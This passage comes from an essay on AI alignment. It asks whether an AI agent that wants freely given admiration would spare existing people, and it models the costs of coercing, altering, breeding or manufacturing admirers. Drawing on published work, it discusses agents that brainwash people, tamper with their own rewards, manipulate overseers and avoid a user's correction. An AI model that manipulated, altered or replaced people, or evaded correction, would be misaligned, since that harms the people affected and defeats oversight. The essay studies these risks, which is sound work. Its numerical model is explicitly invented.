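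Frankfurt also argued that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. In one version of his example, a neuroscientist has put a device in someone's brain that will force him to make a certain choice if he shows signs of choosing otherwise. The person makes that choice on his own, so the device does nothing. Many philosophers, including Pereboom, agree that the device does not excuse him. An agent that accepted this could put such a device in everyone's head and count all admiration as free unless a device switched on. Nobody in that world could withhold admiration, so this kind of freedom is not enough for the hopeful argument.

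Other philosophers think a person's history matters. In *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, Cyr (2019) describes Beth, a student with hobbies and friends, whose professor wants her to do nothing but study. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly change what she cares about. Beth is surprised to find she would rather study than go camping, but she weighs the reasons and stays at home. In a grimmer example from Mele, psychologists give a gentle woman named Sally the values of a contented killer while she sleeps. She wakes, approves of her new desires and murders a neighbour. Her mind is now organised much like the killer's, but most people blame only him, because he made himself what he is.

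Mele's explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to control her own mental life. De Marco calls accounts like this "bypassing" views in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*. John Christman proposed a different test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. She must be able to judge the process clearly, so it must not have damaged her ability to object to it.

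Still others think Sally is unfree because she is carrying out a manipulator's plan. This would also explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, where Diana had no existing abilities to bypass. But De Marco and Cyr describe a third woman, Natalie, whose character changes exactly as Sally's did because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie is not responsible either, a manipulator cannot be the whole explanation. Fischer argues in *Zygote Argument Remixed* that a maker's intentions are irrelevant. If two parents conceived a child hoping that he would do some particular thing thirty years later, he would be no less responsible for doing it.

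### Four admirers

Suppose the agent wants people to admire its mathematics. It shows one woman its best proofs and its failures, and she concludes that it is a great mathematician. It shows a second woman only the successes. It breeds a third from a long line of people who were unusually fond of proofs, and builds a fourth, an artificial mind with the same taste. We can compare these cases with Beth's if we imagine that neuroscientists gave her a love of the agent's mathematics instead of a love of her studies.

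| Admirer | Frankfurt: is she content with her attitude? | Mele: did it bypass her judgment? | Christman: would she have resisted how it arose? | Did another agent's plan produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by all the evidence | Free | Free | Free | Free, if honest persuasion is allowed |
| Persuaded by selected evidence | Free | Doubtful | Probably not free | Doubtful |
| Bred | Free | Free | Free, if she does not mind | Not free |
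| Built | Free | Free | Free, if she does not mind | Not free |
| Altered as an adult | Free | Not free | Probably not free | Not free |

The woman who saw only the successes judged them with her own abilities, but the agent hid evidence she needed to judge well. Most people are annoyed to discover that somebody has been choosing their evidence, so she probably fails Christman's test. On Mele's view, whether she counts as free depends on whether hiding evidence bypasses someone's judgment or only misleads it.

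The bred and built admirers do surprisingly well on tests of freedom. The agent never bypassed their abilities, since they had none before it made them, which De Marco and Cyr identify as a persistent problem for bypassing views. Christman's test is hardly stricter. If the bred woman learned why her ancestors had met, she might not mind, just as most of us don't mind how our grandparents met. The agent could even have bred people not to mind. Christman would ask whether that had impaired their ability to think about it, but they could think clearly about their origins and still not mind.

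In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer argues for a positive historical condition instead of Mele's negative one. Under his condition, a person must have had the right kind of past, and avoiding the wrong kind is not enough. A mind created already full of admiration would probably fail this test. One that had to grow up, make mistakes and come to see its judgments as its own might pass, so an agent that wanted free artificial admirers would have to let them develop in this way.

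Both made admirers could also be good judges. The agent gave them a taste for proofs but did not decide in advance what they would think of any particular proof, so if its mathematics got worse, they would notice and admire the agent less. A mind that adored the agent whatever it did would fail this test. An agent that wanted free and competent admirers would therefore do better to design their tastes than their verdicts, and it would then only have to be the best at what they liked.

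An admirer designed from the start may be as free as anybody if she has a real chance of changing her mind, and even people who think determinism rules out freedom might accept this. De Marco and Cyr discuss cases in which chance leaves it open until the last moment what a manipulated person will do. People manipulated in adulthood still seem not to be responsible in these cases. But De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case of this kind in which someone designed the person from the start, and they think it is difficult to describe a designed person who meets the usual conditions for undetermined freedom but still seems unfree.

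### Dogs and foxes

Dogs are the nearest thing we have to a species bred for attachment to another. In a 2017 study in *Science Advances*, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared 18 dogs with 10 captive wolves that were used to people. The dogs spent more time close to humans and were more inclined to look at a person instead of working on a puzzle box with food inside. The researchers linked this sociability to variants in and around genes that are missing in people with Williams-Beuren syndrome, whose features include extreme friendliness, even towards strangers. The sample was small, and many other genes must affect how dogs behave, but the result suggests that domestication made friendliness easier to trigger.

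Breeding also seems to have made dogs more appealing to us. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019) dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves. The dogs had a well-developed muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while the wolves usually had only a few fibres in its place. When the researchers filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine wolves meeting a stranger, the dogs raised their inner eyebrows more often and more strongly. This movement makes the eyes look larger and sadder. Bridget Waller and colleagues had earlier found that shelter dogs that made it more often found homes sooner. The trait could have spread without anyone planning it, if people simply looked after the dogs whose faces they liked.

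The Russian farm-fox experiment shows how quickly deliberate breeding can work. Dmitry Belyaev began it in Siberia in 1959, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut described the first forty years in *American Scientist* in 1999. They started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens from fur farms. In each generation they bred from no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females, choosing those that were least afraid of people and least aggressive towards them. They did not train the foxes, to ensure that any change was genetic. The tamest, called the "elite", whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. These foxes made up 18 per cent of the pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations.

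Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised the usual account of this experiment in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred them since the nineteenth century. Some traits credited to Belyaev's selection, such as white patches in the coat, had appeared there long before. They mainly dispute the idea that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, spots and other features of domestic animals. They do not deny that selection made the foxes tamer. But these foxes were not wild to begin with, so their rapid progress may overstate how fast a wild species would change.

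Prestige depends on a judgment of somebody's skill, but a dog or a fox bred for tameness greets people eagerly before it knows anything about them, so it is not an admirer in the full sense. Humans bred to have the same temperament would like the agent, but they would also like its rivals, so their praise would be no evidence of its merit. Dogs do keep some independence, because breeding has made them quick to become attached without fixing whom they become attached to. They learn to avoid people who hurt them and often prefer one member of a family to the rest.

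Most dog owners know that people bred dogs to be affectionate, and they still enjoy it when their dog runs to the door. They may not feel they have gained prestige, but they do feel liked, and in Byrnes's theory Approval Reward covers both. Parents also enjoy the admiration of their small children, whom they made and brought up and who have hardly met anyone else. If engineers copied this human motive into an agent, the agent might well be satisfied with admirers it had bred.

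### Servants who are glad to serve

Some philosophers think a person could be wholly content with a purpose that somebody else gave her. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to build artificial people who want to do our chores. In his view, a robot that loves doing laundry is not a slave, because it is doing what it most wants to do. We did not choose our basic desires either. Evolution gave us a liking for food and company, and we do not consider ourselves enslaved when we act on it. If Petersen is right, the tastes of somebody built to love mathematics and admire those who do it well are as much her own as ours are.

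Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious space probe that matters morally as much as a human being. Its makers have designed it to want to die studying the sun, and it flies to its death in high spirits. Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers have wronged it, because it does not value its own life as it should. They argue that we should build such beings only with a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to examine their values and perhaps change them.

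The two sides are arguing about what makers owe to the beings they make, so a servant could be free and still have a complaint against its maker. But Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirements are also a good test of whether admiration is free. A built admirer who met them could ask whether mathematics deserved so much of her attention and decide to take up gardening. She could also conclude that an agent that makes people to be admired by them is not very admirable. A maker that wanted free admiration would have to allow this, which means it could not guarantee that it would be admired. It might lose some admirers, but few if it had predicted well.

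### Which kind of freedom would protect people who already exist?

A structural view like Frankfurt's would not protect people alive today. An agent that wanted only admirers who were content with their own attitudes could change everyone's mind overnight, as long as it also made them glad of the change.

A strict view of freedom would fail for a different reason. Pereboom thinks that nobody, manipulated or not, deserves praise or blame in the sense at issue. An agent looking for the freedom that this requires would not find it in Sally or in the rest of us, so it would have no reason to treat us differently from people it had altered. A view that required only undetermined choices would not favour us either, since the agent could build people who make such choices.

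Mele's view does better, because if the agent altered an existing adult, that person's admiration would no longer count as free. But the agent could still breed or build replacements whose admiration counted in full. It could also leave existing people unaltered and give them no help, or take the resources they live on, if new admirers would make better use of the space. The bypassing view doesn't rule this out, though it might not be worthwhile for the agent.

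The condition would protect people who are already here only if the agent discounted admiration that it had arranged by altering, breeding or building minds. The people it had not made would then be its main source of admiration worth having. This motive would be close to that of Hick's hypnotist, who cannot enjoy trust that he induced himself. The agent could also apply this standard fairly easily, as long as it did not avoid knowing what it had done.

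Such a motive would still have to allow for persuasion, even though persuasion is also a way of arranging admiration. An agent that could not count anyone it had set out to impress could not seek prestige. A reasonable rule would be to count people who had seen fair evidence and could have reached the opposite verdict, but the agent itself would judge what was fair.

The history of dogs suggests another way around the rule. People turned wolves into dogs partly by feeding the ones they liked, without planning to breed devotion. An agent that gave more help to people who admired it might find after some centuries that its admirers had left more descendants than other people, and that those descendants were more inclined to admire it. The agent would not have designed or altered anyone, so if its motive ruled out only deliberate plans, it could count them all as free.

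## When is it cheaper to coerce, alter or manufacture admirers than to earn admiration?

An agent that could alter or build admirers might not choose to earn admiration from ordinary people. In Steven Byrnes's 2026 dialogue about how people behave once they have great power, the pessimist says that a superhuman agent that wanted human admiration would brainwash people into adoring fans, then modify their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human has ever felt. The optimist accepts that Approval Reward produces desires of this kind, but he puts his hope in the pride in one's own virtues that it also produces.

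Similarly, Byrnes thinks an agent that wants people to be pleased with its answers in the long run would try to take over the world and brainwash them. Another of his posts, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, includes the general point that an agent built to maximise a human's evaluation will manipulate or deceive that human to get a better one. These predictions assume that tampering with people is easier than impressing them. Which method an agent would choose depends on how hard each one is and how much the agent values the admiration it produces.

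### Mink and its predecessors

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine fulfils a request in a destructive way nobody foresaw. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of asking an AI to make people smile. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom's AI does this by paralysing their faces. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes an AI that maximises human pleasure without using whole people, by filling vats with trillions of dopamine circuits and dosing them with chemicals.

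*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a similar story about a machine that wants something close to admiration. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the machine is Mink, a chatbot whose makers program it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to talk to it all day and say how delightful it is. In another, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and builds partners who are always delighted. In a third, certain nonsense inputs set off its engagement detector more strongly than any real conversation, so it has its artificial partners send it those inputs forever.

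The AI entrepreneurs Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. That is a fair criticism of the Mink story, since each ending follows from a taste that Yudkowsky and Soares simply gave Mink. But they also make an argument about efficiency that doesn't depend on Mink.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the book's website, imagines an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on humans, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical one and store the clones using few resources. The essay compares this to egg farming, where farmers bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago and kept them in whatever conditions made eggs cheapest.

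The comparison with hens fails in one respect, because caging a hen doesn't spoil its eggs, but caging a person may make their admiration worthless to an agent that wants it to be free. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might treat people well if it cared about them directly, and say only that a preference for something else, such as truth or beauty, would not be enough. A desire for free admiration falls between these cases, because the agent wants something from people and their freedom is part of what it wants.

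### A model of the choice

A simple model can show how strong that part would have to be. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the agent has a fixed budget to spend on admirers. Each admirer costs *c* to create and keep, and gives an amount of admiration *a*. The agent also gives each kind of admirer a credit φ between 0 and 1, according to how far it thinks that kind of admiration counts. If it counts free admiration in full and considers an altered person's admiration half as good, φ is 1 for free people and 0.5 for altered ones. Spending one unit of the budget on a given kind of admirer then yields

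φ × *a* ÷ *c*.

If the agent wants the largest possible total of admiration, it should put all its resources into whichever kind of admirer gives the most admiration per unit of resources. Suppose a free human takes one unit of resources and gives one unit of admiration. An altered human takes the same resources but gives 100 units of admiration, because the agent has enlarged her capacity for adulation. A manufactured admirer also gives 100 units, but takes only a thousandth of the resources to run.

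| Kind of admirer | Admiration (*a*) | Cost (*c*) | Admiration per unit spent | Free humans win only if φ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free human | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Altered human | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Manufactured admirer | 100 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.00001 |

An agent could value a manufactured admirer's praise at a thousandth of a free person's and still gain 100 times as much by manufacturing admirers as by earning admiration, so ordinary distaste for fake admiration would not protect anyone. The people who felt better after a computer's empty compliments in Fogg and Nass's experiment evidently valued those compliments somewhat, and a drive copied from that response would probably have a φ well above 0.01.

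If manufactured admirers earned no credit (φ = 0), the agent would gain nothing by making them, however few resources that took. But it would need a very reliable way to tell which admirers were free. If it mistook one manufactured admirer in 10,000 for a free person, the average credit would be 0.0001, which is ten times too high. The agent could raise that average by studying which manufactured admirers had passed as free and making more like them.

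An agent that gets less satisfaction from each extra unit of admiration still prefers more to less, so it still picks the method with the highest yield. Similarly, someone who cares less about each extra pound as she gets richer will still take the better paid of two otherwise identical jobs. If the agent could be completely satisfied, it might stop at some point and leave the rest of the world alone, but it would have no reason to use free people to get there.

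Doubt about φ could lead the agent to keep some admirers free. Suppose its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of total admiration, and it thinks there is a one in ten chance that manufactured admiration counts for nothing. If it spent everything on manufactured admirers, it would risk having no admiration at all, which is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale. Its best plan is to spend about a tenth of its budget on free people. Philosophers disagree enough about freedom to give an agent grounds for such doubt. However, the agent's reward function may count manufactured admiration whatever philosophers think, which would leave the agent with little doubt.

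### When free admirers keep a share

The result changes if free admiration and manufactured admiration are different goods to the agent, in the way that food and music are to us. Cheap music doesn't make anybody give up food. Suppose each good has its own logarithmic returns, and the agent spends *x* of its budget *B* on free admirers and the rest on manufactured ones. Its satisfaction is then

ln(*x*) + φ ln(*B* − *x*) + a constant.

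All the prices are in the constant. If manufactured admirers became half as expensive, the agent's satisfaction would rise by φ ln 2 however it had divided its budget, so it would have no reason to change the division. The best division is the one where another unit spent on either good would add the same amount:

1/*x* = φ/(*B* − *x*), so *x*/*B* = 1/(1 + φ).

If the agent values the two goods equally, free admirers get half of the budget. If φ is 0.01, they get 99 per cent. (Taken literally, the formula makes having no free admirers infinitely bad. Adding 1 inside each logarithm removes that problem, and the shares stay about the same when the budget is large.)

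People seem to treat praise and respect as somewhat separate. Chatbots now offer nearly unlimited praise for almost nothing, yet most of their users still want the respect of colleagues and friends. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's praise may be a poor substitute for that respect, and nobody knows how people would behave if it became a good one.

Even a very small share of an agent's resources could be enough for everyone alive. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that harvested the Sun's energy could leave us all of our sunlight and lose almost nothing. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another essay by Yudkowsky and Soares, considers an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". They doubt that this would go well, because preferences affect one another.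 People who love nature would still like to get rid of agonising parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to alter them.

An agent that enjoyed both intense and freely given admiration might leave people free to refuse but steer their culture, over generations, towards finding it wonderful. The model does not account for this because it assumes that the intensity of admiration and the freedom with which it is given are independent.

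Even the resources the agent spends on free admirers might go to beings other than existing humans. The agent will spend them in whatever way produces the most free admiration. If it can create free beings who need less room than we do and are more likely to admire it, it will spend all of those resources on them and none on the billions of people already here. An agent could therefore devote 99 per cent of its total resources to free admirers and still let every human now alive die. Existing people are safe only if the agent wants admiration from them in particular, or if replacing them takes more resources than keeping them.

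Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* complicates the objection to this replacement. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares consider it minor or unimportant that our descendants' values will change even without AI. People living a thousand years from now may be strangers to us whatever the agent does. But that is little comfort to people alive now, who would rather grow old among strangers than be replaced.

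An agent's behavior while it was weak would not reveal which version of the drive it had. An agent with a φ of 0.5 and one with a φ of 0 would both work hard to impress free people as long as neither could make admirers who weren't free. The agent itself might not know which version it had. The Astral Codex Ten review compares Mink to someone who has never heard of opioids and sincerely says she wants the usual things in life.

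### Threats and guards

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky modelled an employer who can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes it worse for a worker to refuse a job. In their model, coerced workers put in more effort, and employers use more coercion on workers who have worse alternatives. Coercion is also better suited to jobs that don't require workers to invest in skills useful only to that employer.

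If nobody could stop the agent, people would have no alternative to serving it, so it could coerce them with very little force. But it might want admirers to spend years learning to understand its mathematics, and people under threat have little reason to learn more than they need to recite the right praise. Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slave masters could get hard labour by inflicting pain, but that pain worked badly for tasks that required care, so masters tended to offer the slaves who did those tasks rewards and even a chance of freedom. Sincere admiration is even harder to force than careful work, because people can't admire on command even if they try.

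Coercing admirers is therefore a poor strategy for an agent with almost any kind of prestige drive. If signs of admiration are enough, machines can produce them with fewer resources than captives can. If the agent wants people to mean what they say, threats get it almost nothing, so coercion would not be worthwhile even if guarding the captives took no resources. Mink's cages make sense only if its detector requires a human speaker but doesn't register whether the speaker is sincere.

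Threats would still be an easy way to silence critics. An agent that counted only freely given admiration could be tempted to use them, unless it also refused to count admirers who had been kept from hearing the criticism.

### The price of persuasion

Persuasion doesn't require tampering with people's brains, and machines are already very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

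Compared with a neutral chat, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 14. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this raised their score only to 9.7. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had a better estimated score than the AI.

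The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. People could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

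In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers earned an unusually high £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. An AI could hold the same conversation for far less.

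None of this research measured prestige. Someone can change her mind about a policy without admiring whoever persuaded her, although people in the donation experiment did rate the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and people who were free to ignore the agent might not spend 14 minutes with it.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An agent that relied on talk would therefore have to keep talking to its admirers,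 though it might need to rewire their brains only once. Real achievements would help sustain admiration, because each new cure would give people another reason to admire the agent.

These results are mildly encouraging about honesty. If false claims persuade no better than true ones, an agent with many real achievements can stick to true claims without being less persuasive. It would have a reason to lie only about its failures or about actions people would condemn. But if false claims persuade just as well, an agent that had run out of real achievements could stay admired by making them up.

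### What it costs to alter, breed or build admirers

Altering people would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has now, and nobody knows whether the result would be worth it. Byrnes's pessimist supposes that people could be made to feel previously impossible amounts of adulation, but if they could feel only twice the usual amount, *a* would be 2 instead of 100. The agent would then prefer free humans whenever φ was below 0.5, so even a modest dislike of altered admirers would be enough to protect people from alteration.

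Breeding people to admire the agent would take few resources but a long time. Belyaev's foxes needed 30 to 35 generations before most of the pups belonged to the tamest group. At 25 years per human generation, the same programme would take at least 750 years. An agent that cared about total future admiration might be willing to wait that long, though cloning or genetic engineering would be faster.

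Manufactured admirers could need very little energy. Humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person, including industry, transport and heating, while a human brain runs on about 20. An artificial mind that needed only as much power as a brain would use less than a hundredth of the energy a person does now. To reach the thousandth in the model, it would have to be about eight times as efficient as a brain. A program that wrote letters of praise but felt nothing could need much less power, though it would satisfy only an agent that cared about signs of admiration.

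Coercing, altering or manufacturing admirers would probably take fewer resources as the agent's technology improved. The resources needed to support a free person can't fall as far, because people need food, space and the means to do things that have nothing to do with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farmers still raise cattle because synthetic beef is hard to make, and that there would be far fewer cows if it were easy. A prestige-seeking agent might likewise treat people well for decades, then stop when it learned to make a good enough substitute.

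### The costs of leaving people free

If people are free to judge, some will be unimpressed. In the town where 600 of 1,000 people admire the agent, it has to support all 1,000, so it spends 1.67 units per admirer instead of 1. It could spend less by evicting the other 400, but then nobody who remained could safely change their mind. An agent that wanted free admiration would have to support the unimpressed people too, or fill the town with people who were likely to admire it anyway.

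The assumption that nobody can stop the agent applies only to people as they are now. A free society might eventually build an equally powerful rival. Suppose the chance of this is one in a thousand each year, and the rival would take everything. The agent would then have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999 to the power of 1,000). An agent that cared about the distant future would give up a great deal of present admiration to remove that risk.

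The agent could protect its position from rival machines without killing or altering anyone. It could forbid research on powerful machines and watch for violations, and people could still think whatever they liked about the agent. Whether their admiration still counted as free would depend on whether the agent also suppressed arguments against the ban. But the agent could also lose admirers to a charismatic human leader or to a religion that considered it wicked, and those threats would be harder to forbid without affecting people's judgment.

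### Better judges than humans

An agent that valued competent admirers might have a defensible reason to replace human ones. Most people can't follow a difficult proof, so their praise is weak evidence that it is good. The agent could build minds that understood its work, let them criticise it, and enjoy their approval more because they were free to withhold it. These minds would not be flatterers, and they might be as free as we are and far better qualified to judge.

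The hopeful argument relies on the agent needing free and competent judges. But the more the agent cared about competence, the less it would care about human opinion once better judges were available. Mathematicians, for example, mostly want to impress other mathematicians. In the model, free artificial judges could have a φ of 1 while humans, who admire what they don't understand, had a φ of 0.1. If both gave the same amount of admiration, the agent would prefer the artificial judges as long as they took less than ten times the resources that people did.

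Assuming that human admiration counts for something doesn't prevent this, because it could count for very little. Human opinion might still matter where the agent's work affected human lives. For example, people are the best judges of whether their own pain has gone, so an agent that wanted admiration as a healer would need human patients. But it could then decide that sick people were more useful to it than healthy ones.

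A designer could try to make the drive respond only to humans, but the agent would then need a way to recognise them. Byrnes thinks our brains do this partly with crude cues, such as faces, the way people walk and the sound of speech, and that these cues sometimes make us care about things that aren't people, such as teddy bears. If engineers used similar cues, a manufactured admirer with a human face and voice might pass as human. A stricter test, based on ancestry or on having a living human brain, would exclude such imitations but still allow clones and specially bred humans.

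### When seeking prestige becomes dominance

A human who wants prestige but threatens people gets dominance instead. An agent with more options could get something that is neither prestige nor dominance. We can call it counterfeit prestige, meaning admiration that looks like a free response to skill but has another cause.

| Method | Why the admirer defers | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Showing people real achievements and fair evidence | They judge that it deserves it | Prestige |
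| Deceiving people about its record | They judge freely, but on false evidence | Counterfeit prestige |
| Threatening people | Refusing would cost them | Dominance |
| Altering people against their will | The alteration makes them | Counterfeit prestige, which the agent got by force |
| Breeding or building people who cannot refuse | They have no other response | Counterfeit prestige |
| Building free and competent judges | They judge that it deserves it | Prestige, but not among humans |

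A person whose mind has been altered isn't deferring out of fear, so her admiration doesn't fit the usual definition of dominance. But the agent had to overpower her to alter her, and she may have fought it. She would have called that domination, and she stopped objecting only because the agent altered her mind. Anthropologists haven't needed a word for this because no human chief has been able to alter people's minds in this way.

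Manufactured admirers raise a similar problem. Making them does not in itself harm anyone, and an agent could in principle build a trillion of them on an uninhabited planet. But if it wants as much admiration as possible, any land or energy that people use could support more admirers. Taking these resources would require force, so the agent might dominate everyone to get them even if it had no wish to dominate. Byrnes's proposal to leave out the human wish to be feared would not prevent this, because the agent would use force as a means and would not have to enjoy it.

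## Would letting today's admirers judge each plan keep the agent from remaking them?

If an agent altered people to adore it, they would be delighted with the result, though most of them would have been horrified by the plan. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed agents that choose plans by how people judge those plans now, before the agent can change anyone's mind. This might also protect existing people better than a wish for freely given admiration does. An agent with that wish could replace them with new people who admire it freely, but few people would admire a plan to replace them.

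### The same plans, judged before and after

Suppose the agent can either do honest work, such as curing diseases, or alter its audience. Today's audience would score the honest work at 6, and so would the audience after the work is done. Today's audience would score the plan to alter them at −10, but once altered, they would score it at 100.

An agent that maximises the admiration its audience will feel later scores honest work at 6 and altering everyone at 100, so it alters everyone. An approval-directed agent, which picks the plan its audience would approve of now, still scores honest work at 6 but scores altering everyone at −10, so it does the honest work. The two agents can have the same beliefs, and both know that altered people would be overjoyed, but the approval-directed agent counts that joy only as far as today's audience does.

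In symbols, let A₀ be today's audience and let A(*p*) be the audience that plan *p* would leave behind. The agent that maximises later admiration picks the plan with the highest

score of *p*, as judged by A(*p*),

and the approval-directed agent picks the plan with the highest

score of *p*, as judged by A₀.

An agent that consults today's admirers, A₀, can't raise a plan's score by changing the judges, because A₀ is the same for every plan. It could do so if it consulted A(*p*), the admirers as they would be after plan *p*.

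### From tampering with a reward to tampering with people

Researchers first used this idea to stop machines from tampering with themselves. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the problem as an agent's incentive to shortcut its reward sensor. Something similar happened in animals in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats pressed the button that switched on the current until they forgot to eat and sleep.

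Most people who hear about those rats don't want an electrode. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains why he similarly doesn't want to take up methamphetamine. He predicts that addiction would change his motives until he no longer cared about his health or his wife. He cares about them now, so he counts that change as a loss, even if he might be content as an addict.

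In 2011 the AI researcher Daniel Dewey described agents that reason this way, and he credited the idea to Nick Hay, who had written about it in 2005. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet the problem, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent predict possible futures and score them all with the reward function it has when it chooses.

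Everitt and colleagues express the difference as a small change in what the agent adds up:

ordinary agent: Σ R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ)

agent that uses its current reward function: Σ R(*S*ₜ; Θₖ)

Here *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, Θₜ is the reward function the agent will have by then, and Θₖ is the one it has at time *k*, when it is choosing. An ordinary agent can increase its total by replacing Θₜ with a function that gives higher rewards. The other agent gains nothing from doing so, because its future reward function doesn't appear in the sum.

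In one example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the user will correct the reward function if the robot passes him. The robot can also flip two switches that set the reward for each rock and each diamond to +1 or −1. An ordinary agent sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the user, because after a correction it would stop collecting rocks, which its current function rewards.

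The designer can remove this reason for avoiding the user by having the robot plan as though it would always want rocks, whatever happened. The robot then neither avoids him nor seeks him out, but it might pile up rocks that it later has to clear away. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same difficulty in agents that learn what to value while they work. Most values would lead such an agent to prevent any further change in its values, and it has many chances to do so while it is learning.

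A prestige-seeking agent might try to prevent changes in its audience in the same way. Suppose today's audience loves the agent's symphonies, but their grandchildren would prefer different music. If the agent scores future worlds by today's tastes, it has a reason to ban other music. But if today's audience judges the plan itself, most of them would probably object to a ban that kept their grandchildren from choosing. So today's audience needs to judge both the agent's plan and its outcome.

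### The easy problem and the hard problem

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the AI researcher Abram Demski calls an agent's tampering with its own reward the "easy problem of wireheading", because scoring plans with the current reward function removes the incentive to tamper. The "hard problem" arises when that function depends on how much people like what the agent does. The agent can then raise its score by manipulating those people, without changing its own code. A prestige drive has the hard problem because its success depends on what other people think of the agent.

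Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent in 2014. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available option if he thought about it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh would give a low rating to an action meant to manipulate him, so the agent would not take it.

Demski sees this as the solution to the easy problem applied a second time. That solution has the agent judge plans with its current reward function, and an approval-directed agent replaces the function with a person's judgment. He adds that this creates two new problems, because the agent needs a learned model of the person's judgment, which may be wrong, and has to compete with agents that plan ahead for results.

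### A plan that the stand-in misjudges

No real audience could judge every plan. Byrnes points out in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that one person in ordinary life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful work by an artificial agent would probably require billions or trillions of such judgments. So the agent would need a learned model to predict its audience's judgments.

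Suppose the agent now thinks of a third plan, to give every child a free and endlessly patient tutor. The lessons are good, but over forty years they leave people unable to take anyone else's work seriously. The stand-in accounts for only the good lessons.

| Plan | Score the stand-in predicts | Score from people today who understood the plan | Score from the audience afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
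| Honest work | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Altering everyone at once | −10 | −10 | 100 |
| Slow influence through tutors | 7 | −5 | 80 |

The approval-directed agent picks the tutors because they score 7 and the alternative scores 6. It is following its design and has no hidden wish to corrupt anyone. It is gentler than the agent that maximises later admiration, which would still alter everyone at once, but it too ends up with an audience that can't judge it.

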